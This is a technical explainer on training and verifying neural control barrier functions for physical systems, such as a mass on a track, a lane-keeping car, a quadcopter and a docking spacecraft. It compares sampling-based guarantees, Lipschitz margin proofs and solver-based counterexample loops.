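Consider a mass of 1 on a frictionless track, with position x, velocity v and force u, so that dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Engineers call this system a double integrator. The controller u = −x − 2v pulls the mass back to x = 0. Take B = x² + xv + v² − c, whose zero-level set is a tilted ellipse that grows with c. Its Lie derivative is

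dB/dt = (2x + v)v + (x + 2v)(−x − 2v) = −(x + v)² − 2v².

This is negative everywhere except at x = v = 0, so the derivative condition holds for every c > 0 and does not limit the size of the region.

Suppose the mass must stay within |x| ≤ 1. The ellipse extends to |x| = √(4c/3), so it fits if c ≤ 0.75. Suppose also the motor can deliver a force of at most 1. On the ellipse, (x + 2v)² + 3x² = 4c, so the controller applies its greatest force, 2√c, as the mass passes through x = 0. This force is within the limit only if c ≤ 0.25. The area of the ellipse is proportional to c, so the force limit cuts the certified area to a third, from 2.72 to 0.91.

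A different controller can recover the lost area. It applies the force −x − 2v when that lies between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise. On the ellipse with c = 0.75, the Lie derivative for this clipped controller is still below −0.6 everywhere, so the larger region is forward invariant. The limit reduced the region only for a controller that had to stay linear throughout it. Training both networks together can adjust the controller in this way to enlarge the region, provided that the closed loop in the loss includes the force limit. Otherwise, the loss is computed on motions that the machine cannot produce.

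Zhao and colleagues build the limit into the controller by clipping its output layer. They chose clipping over a smooth bounded function because its straight pieces are easier to verify. But the clipped function is flat where the output is at a limit, so the controller receives no gradient from that state during training, even if it is steering as hard as possible in the wrong direction. Training can then reduce the violation only by changing the barrier network, for instance to exclude the state from the region.

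The method in *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (2022) found a much larger safe set with unlimited input than with input limited to ±9. Some of the states excluded under the limit are probably so close to the unsafe set that no permitted input could turn the system away in time.

### Explicit controller or run-time filter

The alternative to joint training is to train only a control barrier function and choose the inputs by optimisation while the system runs. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) developed this approach for systems with input limits in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their loss contains no controller and instead uses the lowest Lie derivative that any permitted input could achieve at each state on the boundary of the region. If that value is positive, no permitted input can keep the state inside the region.

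The minimum is easy to compute if the velocity depends linearly on the input and the permitted inputs form a shape with flat sides, because the best input is then always at a corner. For the mass on the track, the corners are u = 1 and u = −1, and the minimum is (2x + v)v − |x + 2v|. On the ellipse with c = 0.75, this minimum is never above −0.75, so this B is a valid control barrier function at the larger size. Checking this doesn't require training a controller.

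Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadcopter carrying an upright pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. The pendulum must not tip over and the quadcopter must not roll too far. They compared three methods:

- Their trained function had a permitted safe input at 99.0% of sampled boundary states, and between 99.0% and 99.6% of simulated runs stayed inside the region, depending on the controller being filtered.
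- A hand-designed function reached 78.7% at the boundary. Its region was 54 times larger, but about a fifth of the runs left it.
- Model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step, was about as safe as the trained function. Its region was only 8% as large.

The trained function still fails at about 1% of boundary states. At those states the run-time optimisation has no solution, so the guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues forgo formal proof so that their method can scale, and their figures therefore come from samples and simulations.

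*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* points out that an explicit controller needs no online optimisation. Such a controller therefore can't fail because an optimisation problem has no solution. If verification succeeds, the proof covers the exact control law that will run.

The argument for the filter is that it separates safety from performance. The car tracked poorly because one network had to serve both purposes. An engineer can instead add a filter to a controller that already tracks well, and keep the filter when replacing that controller.

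The version of the filter that Liu and colleagues use steps in only at the boundary, which makes the input jump. If a computer reads the state at intervals, the system may also cross the boundary between readings. In their simulations they therefore predict the next state and apply the safe input one step before a crossing. The condition dB/dt ≤ −αB gives smoother inputs, but it restricts the input at every state instead of only on the boundary.

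Some methods combine the two approaches. *FESSNC* (2024) trains a neural controller on a safety loss and then projects it, adjusting it to satisfy the barrier condition. The projection provides the guarantee, so training only has to bring the controller close to satisfying the condition. However, the method assumes the barrier function is already known.

For a small system with a fixed task and limited computing power, the explicit controller is usually the better choice. The filter is better when a good controller already exists or the task changes often.

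### Starting from an existing controller

Zhao and colleagues start both networks from random weights. At first, the barrier network's gradient is unrelated to safety, so the third term pushes the controller in arbitrary directions until B takes on a sensible shape. They had to restart some training runs that never reached zero loss, in one case three times.

Starting from a controller that already works avoids part of this difficulty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) first train a controller to perform well, then alternate between training it further and verifying a neural barrier certificate until they have a controller with a proof. The controller can still change if the search for a certificate fails, which is not the case when a finished controller is certified afterward.

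How much training should be allowed to change the initial controller is a matter of judgement. Suppose training for the mass on the track starts from u = −x − 2v with a force limit of 1. If the controller stays fixed, a barrier function of the form used above can certify at most c = 0.25. If training may change the controller near the limits, c can reach 0.75. If training may change it everywhere, the controller can also lose the good behaviour that made it worth starting from. A simple compromise is to penalise the difference between the new and original outputs.

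*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* starts from a trained controller and certificate for a system whose equations are unknown. The method monitors the running system for behaviour that violates the certificate's property and repairs both networks with new training data extracted from those violations. Because the equations are unknown, a solver cannot verify the repaired networks.

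For stability, *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains its own initial controller and Lyapunov network in a first stage that covers the whole region of interest. This stage ends when fewer than 1% of the states in a search for violations still fail and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. The second stage refines both networks and enlarges the region in which the system provably settles.

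### Certified regions that are too small

The loss is zero for any controller and barrier function that satisfy the three conditions with their tolerances, however small the certified region is. If the mass on the track starts within 0.1 of x = v = 0, the ellipse with c = 0.015 contains every possible starting state and satisfies all the conditions, but its area is only 0.05.

That is small compared with the largest region that any controller could keep safe, which has an area of 5.33. A mass moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop with a force of 1, so it can avoid crossing x = 1 only if x + v²/2 ≤ 1. The mirror-image condition applies when it moves left. The ellipse with c = 0.75 covers about half of this region, the one with c = 0.25 about 17%, and the one with c = 0.015 about 1%.

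The simplest way to keep the region from being tiny is to require a larger initial set. But an engineer often doesn't know in advance which states a controller could keep safe. If the initial set includes a state from which no permitted input can avoid danger, the loss cannot reach zero on a fine enough sample.

Liu and colleagues construct their function so that the region cannot be empty. They start from a function ρ that is at most zero on the permitted states, and define ρ*(x) = (N(x) − N(x_e))² + ρ(x), where N is a network and x_e is a state that any reasonable region should contain, such as the upright equilibrium. The squared term is zero at x_e, so x_e stays in the region. The term is never negative, so training can remove states from the permitted set but cannot add dangerous ones.

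They also add a term that enlarges the region. It applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to the function whose sign defines the region, and sums the results over randomly sampled states. The sum is roughly the number of sampled states outside the region, so lowering it brings states in. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the boundary and less than 0.01 where the function equals 5 or −5, so the term mainly affects states near the boundary.

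With the quadcopter, raising the weight of this term enlarged the region steadily:

| Weight of the enlarging term | Region as a share of the domain's volume |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0057% |
| 10 | 0.0084% |
| 50 | 0.013% |
| 200 | 0.019% |

The shares look tiny mostly because there are ten dimensions. A box that spans 40% of the domain along each of ten axes fills only 0.01% of the domain's volume. Liu and colleagues estimated the volumes from 2.5 million random states, of which about 143 fell in the smallest region and about 478 in the largest, enough to support a threefold increase. They compared regions with similar remaining loss, so the growth did not come from accepting more violations.

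On a simpler problem, balancing a pole on a cart, their region reached 95% of the largest possible volume. On the quadcopter, their region could still have grown, since the region from model predictive control extended further in one two-dimensional slice. They attribute this to the term acting only at scattered points, which does not move parts of the boundary.

Enlarging the region conflicts with two other aims. The tolerance ε₂ pushes the zero-level set away from the unsafe states, which improved tracking for the car. A larger region is also harder to verify because it includes states closer to the limits of what the controller can do. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) shrinks the region during an initial training stage to make the later proof easier, then refines the network using counterexamples and periodic attempts at a formal proof.

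## Why does a zero loss on sampled states not prove safety?

A loss of zero shows that the sampled states satisfy the safety conditions, but the conditions must hold at infinitely many states. Zhao and colleagues trained their first pair of networks for the car until the loss was zero, but the solver did not accept the pair, possibly in part because of the solver's approximations. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes training barrier networks with penalties at sampled states and notes that the result is not necessarily a valid certificate.

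A zero loss on sampled states does not prove safety for three reasons. A condition can fail between samples, samples almost never lie on the zero-level set, and during training it is unclear which samples have to satisfy the derivative condition.

### Violations between samples

If the car's training grid runs from edge to edge of the domain, two neighbouring columns lie at y = 3.176 and y = 3.224, with no samples between them. Suppose the controller steers with u = 0.5 everywhere except in a narrow dip between these columns, where u falls from 0.5 at y = 3.18 to zero at y = 3.2 and returns to 0.5 by y = 3.22. Three of the controller's five neurons are enough to produce this dip.

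The dip does not change the loss, but at y = 3.2, θ = 0.6, on the hand-made ellipse, it raises the Lie derivative from −0.37 to +0.226, so the car leaves the region. The car returns within 0.03 time units because the steering recovers on the far side of the dip. The excursion does no harm here, but the claim that no trajectory leaves the region is false. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce such a sharp dip, but the loss does not prevent it. A much shallower dip is enough to violate a condition that holds by a thin margin.

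### Samples near the zero-level set

Zhao and colleagues' loss tests the strict derivative condition, and so the car's motion, only in the belt |B| ≤ ε₄ around the zero-level set. For the ellipse and ε₄ = 0.01, the belt covers about 0.5% of the domain, or roughly 310 of the 65,536 grid states. The belt also gets thinner as B gets steeper. Multiplying B by 100 leaves the certified region unchanged but makes the belt 100 times thinner, so only about three grid states remain in it. If none remain, the derivative penalty is zero whatever the controller does.

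*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) replaces the sampled belt with simple shapes that together enclose the whole zero-level set. This enclosure requires guaranteed bounds on the network.

### Which samples must satisfy the condition

The discrete-time condition and the −αB condition don't need a belt because they apply throughout the certified region, but that region changes with every training update. As *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) points out, nobody can determine which states have B(x) ≤ 0 until B exists.

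In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) address this problem. One earlier method fixed a set in advance and required every sample in it to satisfy the condition. They object that this is conservative, and that for some systems such a set may be impossible to find.

Their loss instead treats each sample according to the current value of B. In the sign convention used here, a state inside the region must satisfy

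B(x⁺) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x) − L_B·w,

where x⁺ is the next state without disturbance, w is the size of the largest disturbance and L_B limits how steep B is. A disturbance of size w can raise B by at most L_B·w, so the last term covers every disturbance. The slack is the right-hand side minus the left. The loss multiplies it by a weight that is about −½ well inside the region and about +½ well outside, and penalises the product if it is positive. Inside the region, a sample therefore incurs a penalty if it violates the inequality.

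Suppose there is no disturbance, γ = 0.5, and a sample has B = −0.4. B at the next state must then be at most −0.2. If it is 0.1, the slack is −0.3 and the penalty is about 0.15. Training can remove the penalty by improving the controller, or by raising B at the sample until the sample lies outside the region. If B at the sample rises to 0.1 and B at the next state stays at 0.1, the slack is −0.05, but the penalty is zero because the weight is now positive.

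The loss penalizes samples outside the region that satisfy the inequality. Training can remove this penalty by extending the region to include them, so the region tends to grow.

Zero loss guarantees the barrier conditions only at the sampled states. Shakhesi and colleagues therefore alternate training with a verifier that supplies counterexamples. On a laptop, this took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.04. The certified region was an ellipse covering about a third of the permitted disc. A cart-pole with four state variables took about 12 minutes, though its barrier function depends only on the pole's angle and angular velocity. Both barrier functions are quadratic polynomials, which keeps the run-time filter fast. They use the neural controller only to aid training and then discard it, because making it valid at every state would take far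 more samples.

### The margin argument

A check on samples becomes a proof if there is a limit on how much a condition can change between them. Write the condition as c(x) ≤ 0, for example with c = dB/dt + αB. Suppose c changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state x lies within a distance τ of some sample s. Then

c(x) ≤ c(s) + Lτ.

If c(s) ≤ −Lτ at every sample, then c(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

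On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, with L = 10, τ = 0.01 and distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the required margin is Lτ = 0.1. Each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so covering the box takes 100 samples along each axis, or 100ⁿ in total. At a million evaluations per second, checking the 10⁴ samples needed in two dimensions takes 0.01 seconds, while checking the 10¹² needed in six dimensions takes about 12 days.

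More generally, if training achieves a margin of m on this box, the proof needs (L/m)ⁿ samples. Doubling L multiplies this number by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

The same reasoning gives the width of the belt. If B changes by at most L_B per unit of distance, the sample nearest to any boundary state has |B| ≤ L_B·τ, so a belt of that half-width always includes it. On the car's grid, the ellipse needs a half-width of about 0.021, about twice the 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues first used.

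Zhao and colleagues' tolerance ε₃ = 0.01 falls further short. A state can be 0.024 away from its nearest sample in y, so this tolerance would prove the derivative condition only if L were at most about 0.42. For the ellipse with u = y/16 + θ, the Lie derivative changes by up to about 4 per unit of θ, which is well above that limit. Their proof therefore came entirely from the solver.

### Finding a bound on L

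Multiplying the largest possible amplification of each layer in a neural network gives a valid L, but often one that is far too high. Consider N(x) = max(0, 5x) − max(0, 5x − 1) on the interval from −1 to 1. Its slope is 5 between 0 and 0.2 and zero elsewhere. The first layer can amplify a change by 5, and the output layer, with weights 1 and −1, can amplify it by 2. Their product is 10, twice the true maximum, because it allows for the two neurons changing in opposite directions, which they never do. Even the true maximum, used as a global bound, would require equally dense sampling everywhere, although the slope reaches 5 on only a tenth of the interval.

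The bound is usually worse for the Lie derivative, which contains the gradient of B, so its Lipschitz constant L depends on how quickly that gradient changes. The slope of Zhao and colleagues' smooth activation function changes at a rate of up to 25.

Estimating L from samples gives a smaller number but invalidates the proof, because the steepest slope between pairs of samples cannot exceed the true maximum and may be far below it. Samples that miss a violation are also likely to miss the steep slope that allowed it. In the example with the dip, the steering is 0.5 at every grid state, so the estimated slope of the controller is zero, while the true slope inside the dip is 25.

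*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses estimated constants for both the system and the barrier function. It reduces the number of samples needed by dividing the region into bands by barrier function value and choosing a separate sample spacing for each band. With randomly drawn samples, its result holds at a stated confidence level only if the estimated constants are high enough.

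A bound also has to hold everywhere between the sample and the state. This can fail for model predictive control because the control law can change abruptly when a different set of constraints becomes active. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) therefore requires a nearby sample to lie in the same neighbourhood of local Lipschitz continuity as the state, and notes that dense sampling alone does not ensure this.

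Another option is to build the limit into the network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a stability problem. L is then known for each network, but if the limit is too low, the controller cannot react strongly enough. The loss still covers only finitely many states, so removing every violation takes parameter tuning.

### Guarantees for all but a small share of states

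Scenario optimisation draws states at random instead of covering the domain, and bounds the share of all states that could still violate a condition.

Suppose a function chosen before sampling violates its conditions on more than 0.1% of states. The probability that 20,000 random samples all miss the violations is less than 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion. A trained function needs a larger sample, because training fitted it to the same states used to test it. Scenario theory corrects for this by requiring more samples for each parameter the optimisation can adjust.

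*Training with Hard Constraints* applies this to systems with random noise. Its certificate is a function V that is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on initial states, at least β on unsafe states, and decreasing on average outside the goal and unsafe sets. If V meets these conditions, the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

The sampling method starts with a trained controller and a trained certificate network, then freezes everything except the certificate network's last layer. V and its average rate of change are then weighted sums of fixed functions, so each condition at a sampled state becomes a linear inequality in the last layer's weights. A linear program finds the weights that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest β. If the controller could change too, the inequalities would no longer be linear and the theorem would not apply.

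The number of samples the theorem requires grows with the number of adjustable weights and in inverse proportion to ε, the permitted share of violating states. It does not depend on the number of state variables. For a benchmark with ten state variables, 100,000 samples gave ε = 0.0013 in 9.5 seconds, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. A million samples gave ε = 0.00013 in 94 seconds. The benchmark is fairly easy because its drift is linear and its given controller, u = −x, pulls every state towards the origin.

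Ordinary training was also not enough in the experiments. With the last layer left as training had produced it, the linear program had no solution for any of the benchmark systems, and at least one random sample violated a condition every time.

The share ε is measured under the distribution that supplies the samples. In these experiments, 10% of the samples came from each of the initial, goal and unsafe sets, and the rest from elsewhere. In the ten-variable benchmark, the initial set fills only about one part in 10¹³ of the domain, so uniform sampling would almost never have tested it. But since only a tenth of the samples came from the initial set, an ε of 0.0013 still allows violations on up to 1.3% of it.

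### What a small violating set leaves unproved

Whether a region is invariant depends more on where the violations are than on their total size. Suppose the region is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and dx₁/dt = −x₁. Suppose also that dx₂/dt is 1 where |x₁| is below 0.001 and −x₂ where |x₁| is above 0.002, with a linear blend in between. The motion points inwards along the whole edge of the square except for a stretch 0.003 long in the middle of the top, which is about 0.04% of the perimeter. A sample of a thousand random states on the edge misses this stretch about two times in three. Yet every trajectory that starts in the square leaves through this stretch within 9 time units, because x₁ decays towards 0, where x₂ increases.

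The strict boundary condition applies only on the zero-level set, which has no volume. Even if the condition failed at every boundary state, the violating set would have measure zero. A guarantee that the condition holds on all but a small share of the domain is therefore true for any ordinary function and does not prove safety. Probabilistic guarantees of this kind need a condition that applies throughout a volume, as the one in *Training with Hard Constraints* does.

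A region that fills a small fraction of the domain can also be wide when there are many state variables. In ten dimensions, a cube that fills 0.00013 of the domain spans 41% of it along every axis. For a pendulum with two state variables, the sampling method reached an ε of 0.000056, and a square filling that fraction of the domain would span only 0.75% of each axis.

Safety for all future time is especially hard to guarantee. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, under a mild assumption on the disturbances, that a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some initial state only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set. A system with even a small fixed chance of failing at each step will eventually fail. For example, with an independent 10⁻⁴ chance of failure at each step,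 half of all runs fail within about 6,900 steps, which is under six minutes at 20 steps per second. The paper's method therefore uses a barrier certificate to compute a true invariant set, and uses sampling only to bound the chance of reaching that set safely in finite time.

The argument for probabilistic guarantees is that, in high dimensions, the realistic alternative is often no guarantee. With ten state variables, the grid from the margin argument would need 10²⁰ samples. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes a method based on guaranteed bounds that took nearly 32 hours for five state variables, compared with 31 seconds for the sampling method with a million samples. The paper presents sampling as a principled way to check large systems if a small chance of violation is acceptable. If the conditions also hold in the unchecked part, the certificate is fully valid.

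For stability, small violations can also be harmless in theory. *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that enough samples can make the volume of the violating region arbitrarily small, and that the controlled system still settles almost surely if that volume is small enough. A trajectory that crosses a small bad region can resume its approach to the equilibrium. The argument does not carry over to safety, because a system that enters an unsafe state even once has already failed, as when a car leaves its lane and crashes.

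Sampling can support an invariance claim when the samples are possible models of the system instead of states. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) does this for a system with uncertain equations, computing a barrier function from one set of sampled models and testing it on another. If the function passes a large enough test, the region it defines is forward invariant for the true system with high probability. The remaining uncertainty is about which model is correct, since the method leaves out no part of the state space.

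### A proof from finitely many evaluations

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) turn the margin argument into a training method in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*. Their method works in discrete time and needs only sampled states, the next state from each, and a known Lipschitz constant L, not the system's equations.

With two state variables, the samples are the corners of a triangular mesh that covers part of the domain. The barrier function B is a plane over each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it completely. A neural network with the activation max(0, x) represents the same kind of function, but Strong and colleagues optimise the corner values directly, which lets them impose the conditions as hard constraints instead of penalties.

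For each triangle i, they require at every corner x, with next state x⁺,

B(x⁺) − γᵢB(x) + bLcᵢ < 0.

Here b is the steepest slope of B, cᵢ is the length of the triangle's longest side, and γᵢ ≥ 0 is a number chosen for that triangle.

The proof has three steps:

1. Any state in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and because B is flat there, its value is the same weighted average of the corner values.
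2. The next state differs from the weighted average of the corners' next states by at most Lcᵢ, so B differs by at most bLcᵢ, which the extra term in the condition covers.
3. Therefore B(x⁺) ≤ γᵢB(x) at every state in the triangle, and if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0 too.

The numbers γᵢ also determine which samples must satisfy the condition. Where B is positive at all three corners, the optimiser can make the inequality easy to satisfy by choosing a large γᵢ. Inside the region, it can choose a small γᵢ, so that B may rise towards zero but not beyond it. The optimiser adjusts γᵢ and B together, so nobody has to fix the region in advance.

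The error term depends on the size of each triangle, so the mesh needs to be fine only where the condition is tight, while a uniform grid has to be equally fine everywhere. In an extra experiment, Strong and colleagues added samples during training, and most of the refinement was near the boundary of the region.

The method can only find regions whose boundary states move strictly inwards. The nonlinear test system had L = 4.05 and a grid spacing of 0.02, so the longest side of each triangle was 0.028 and Lcᵢ was about 0.115. From every corner on the boundary, the next state therefore had to lie at least 0.115 (about 6% of the domain's width) inside the region. Even so, the region was larger than the one Strong and colleagues obtained from a simple Lyapunov function, x₁² + x₂². For a linear system with a control input, the region came close to the largest possible one.

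All the test systems had two state variables. The nonlinear one used 10,201 samples, and each round of optimisation typically took 1 to 110 seconds, depending on the size of the data set. The same uniform grid in six dimensions would need about 10¹² samples. Building the mesh also becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, though newer algorithms can handle up to 17. The guarantee also depends on L being a true upper bound. Strong and colleagues justify this assumption by citing methods that estimate L from data, but if the estimate is too low, the conditions could hold at every corner of a triangle and still fail inside it.

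## How does a solver check a barrier function and use its counterexamples?

A solver works on the formulas for the networks and the dynamics, so it can cover every state without sampling any. To prove that a condition holds everywhere, an engineer negates it and asks the solver for a state where it fails. For a controller and a barrier function B with fixed weights, this gives three searches:

- a state in the initial set with B(x) > 0
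- a state in the unsafe set with B(x) ≤ 0
- a state in the domain with B(x) = 0 and dB/dt ≥ 0.

If such a state exists, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns the state as a counterexample. If the solver shows that all three formulas are unsatisfiable, no such state exists and the system is safe.

In the third search, for the hand-made lane ellipse with steering u = y/16 + θ, the solver looks for y and θ that satisfy y²/16 + θ² = 1 and (y/8) sin θ − 2θ(y/16 + θ) ≥ 0. The state y = 4, θ = 0 satisfies both, so the solver rejects the ellipse. For the tilted ellipse, the corresponding formula is unsatisfiable.

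The formula encodes both networks, with their weights as constants. Each neuron that computes z = max(0, a) adds a choice: either a ≥ 0 and z = a, or a ≤ 0 and z = 0. Thirty such neurons allow about a billion combinations. Solvers can discard many combinations at once, but Mandal and colleagues note that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

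### The counterexample-guided loop

The loop for a controller and a barrier network runs as follows:

1. Sample states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the rest of the domain.
2. Train both networks until the loss on the samples is zero. If it never gets there, restart from new random weights or change the size of the networks.
3. Insert the trained weights into the three negated conditions and run the solver.
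4. If all three formulas are unsatisfiable, stop. The pair is proved safe.
5. If the solver returns a state, evaluate the condition there directly. If the condition actually holds, the counterexample is spurious, so run the solver with a finer tolerance or retrain with a larger margin.
6. If the condition fails, add the state and a batch of random states near it to the samples, and go back to step 2 with the current weights.

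Step 6 includes nearby states because a network can satisfy a condition at one new sample by bending sharply around it. Mandal and colleagues add these states in the hope that the networks will learn smooth behaviour across the neighbourhood. They also cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 after the first round so that the networks do not overfit to the new states.

Correcting B at one state can break a condition at another, because every weight affects B at many states. Take the system dx/dt = x − x³ again, with B = x² − 1.05². The region is the interval from −1.05 to 1.05, and the motion points inwards at both ends. Suppose the initial set contains x = 1.15, where B is 0.22. Training could bring this state inside by shifting the interval to the right, with B = (x − 0.15)² − 1.05². But this moves the left end to −0.9, where the motion points outwards and B rises at a rate of 0.36. In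 the next round, the solver returns a state near −0.9. With both states in the training data, training has to widen the interval instead of shifting it.

A counterexample alone does not show whether the controller or the barrier function is at fault. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) describes an aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk, with a fixed steering law and a barrier network B of 32 neurons. The solver rejected the pair because B rises at a rate of 1.30 at one state. With no steering, B would fall slightly there, so a safe input exists and the steering law is at fault. Joint training can correct the steering law, whereas a loop that retrains only the barrier function would have to exclude that state from the safe set.

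Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found some direct evidence in *SEEV* that the counterexamples help. They trained barrier networks of four sizes on each of two systems, with three random seeds per size and at most 50 passes through the data. The resulting function passed verification in 12 of the 24 runs with counterexamples, compared with 1 of 24 without them.

### Nonlinear formulas and the solver's tolerance

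The steering example contains a sine, and many systems contain other functions that aren't polynomials. Solvers such as dReal and iSAT3 (the one Zhao and colleagues used for the car) handle these with interval arithmetic. They start from a box that contains every state in question, compute a guaranteed range for each term, and use the constraints to shrink the box. If they find that no point in the box can satisfy the formula, they discard it. Otherwise they split it and repeat the process on each part.

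When θ lies between 0.8 and 1, the lane ellipse's constraint y²/16 + θ² = 1 implies that y²/16 is at most 0.36, so |y| is at most 2.4. On the box with these bounds, the three terms of the Lie derivative, (y/8) sin θ, −yθ/8 and −2θ², are at most 0.26, 0.30 and −1.28. Their sum is at most −0.72, so the solver can rule out a counterexample in the box without splitting it.

At y = 4, θ = 0, the Lie derivative is exactly zero, so splitting can never decide the boxes that contain this state. dReal therefore uses a tolerance δ set by the user. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which is an exact proof that the formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means the formula has a solution if each constraint may be off by up to δ. The state returned with a δ-satisfiable answer may not be a real violation.

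Suppose B = x² − 1.001² for the system dx/dt = x − x³. At x = ±1.001, where B = 0, B falls at a rate of about 0.004, so B is valid. With δ = 0.01, however, dReal may return x = 1.001 as a counterexample, because −0.004 is within 0.01 of zero. With δ = 0.001, even the loosened formula has no solution, so dReal must answer "unsatisfiable". A smaller δ requires dReal to split the domain more, whereas Zhao and colleagues' larger training margins aim to make the conditions hold by more than δ.

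If all the terms are polynomials, a solver can decide exactly whether the formula holds. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, point to Z3, which can do this with a slow algebraic method that divides the state space into cells where each polynomial's sign stays the same.

dReal and Z3 can both be too slow even for small networks. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested them on a polynomial system with two state variables. dReal verified a barrier network with 32 neurons in 1.3 seconds but had not finished one with 64 neurons after three hours. Z3 had not finished one with 20 neurons after three hours, although it verified a network with two layers of ten neurons in 16 seconds.

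### Mixed-integer programming

A neuron with the activation max(0, a) can also become a set of linear constraints with one variable s that must be 0 or 1. If a is known to lie between −2 and 3, the constraints are z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ 3s and z ≤ a + 2(1 − s). With s = 0 they force z = 0, and with s = 1 they force z = a. An optimiser can then search, for example, for the largest value of B on the initial set. If this maximum is at most zero, the condition on that set holds.

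The optimiser first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but the answer too high. At a = 0, z should be 0, but s = 0.4 allows z = 1.2. If the known range of a were ten times wider, the same s would allow z = 12. Tight bounds on each neuron therefore greatly reduce the search.

The method suits discrete time. When the next state is a linear function of the state and the input, the controller, the dynamics and the barrier network form one chain of linear steps and max operations. In continuous time, the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of B by the velocity, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. One approach from 2022, as Ren and colleagues describe it, computes a set containing all possible values of the Lie derivative and runs a mixed-integer program on that set. If the set is too large, the proof can fail even when B is valid.

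### Checks for polynomial barrier functions

If B and the dynamics are polynomials, an algebraic identity can replace the search. For the mass on the track with u = −x − 2v and B = x² + xv + v² − c, multiplying out confirms that

dB/dt = −0.5B − 0.5c − 0.5(x + 1.5v)² − 1.375v².

The squares are never negative, so wherever B = 0, the Lie derivative is at most −0.5c. This proof covers every state, and anyone can check it by hand. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for such identities. It looks for a multiplier of B (here −0.5) and a set of squares that make up the difference. This search is a convex problem that standard software solves.

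This search can fail for a valid B because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. When it fails, it gives no counterexample. It also excludes most neural networks, because their activation functions aren't polynomials.

Linear programming offers a simpler test on a box. Any polynomial on an interval can be written as a weighted sum of Bernstein basis polynomials, which are non-negative there. If all the weights are positive, so is the polynomial. For x² − x + 0.3 between 0 and 1, the weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, so the test is inconclusive, although the polynomial never falls below 0.05. On the half from 0 to 0.5, the weights are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which proves the polynomial is positive there, and by symmetry it is also positive on the other half. The weights depend linearly on the polynomial's coefficients, so a linear program can also search for coefficients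 that pass the test.

### The Fossil tools

Chang, Roohi and Gao applied the joint loop to stability in 2019, using dReal. Abate and co-workers developed a similar loop to train Lyapunov networks for systems with a fixed controller, then one for barrier certificates, and combined the two in 2021 in a program called Fossil. After each round of training, Fossil translates the network into a formula, and an SMT solver such as dReal or Z3 looks for a counterexample.

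In 2023, Edwards and colleagues added joint training of controllers and certificates in Fossil 2.0. The solver checks the trained controller and certificate together, so the result is an explicit control law with its proof. Besides safety and stability, Fossil 2.0 can certify that a system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

Mandal and colleagues criticise Fossil's methods because they check every condition over the whole relevant state space, which can take too much computation. Their docking experiments, in which an ordinary certificate almost always timed out, did not use Fossil. They wrote their own version of its reach-and-avoid certificate because their definition differs slightly and they use a different verifier. The experiments show how much computation the approach takes for one spacecraft, but they do not show how Fossil would have performed.

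### Retraining a docking controller

Mandal and colleagues trained the docking controller with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. They first trained controllers of several sizes and simulated each from 4,000 random starting positions. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but safety varied erratically with size. The controller with two layers of 32 neurons kept to the speed limit in 5% of runs, compared with all runs for two layers of 64 and 92% for two layers of 200.

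For the loop, Mandal and colleagues chose a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30, roughly the smallest networks for which the loop finished in reasonable time. Their verifier was Marabou, a neural network solver. Over one time step, the spacecraft's motion is a linear function of its state and thrust, so Marabou could treat the dynamics exactly. The speed limit is a curved function of the state, so they replaced it with a linear approximation. They also replaced the circular docking area with a smaller square inside it.

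In each round, training adjusted the controller and the certificate together until the loss was zero. For starting positions up to 2 metres from the target along each axis, all five attempts produced a proof, taking 3 to 10 rounds and 1.2 to 2.3 hours. At 3 metres, two of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours, but all five did when the spacecraft only had to reach the region of an existing 2-metre certificate.

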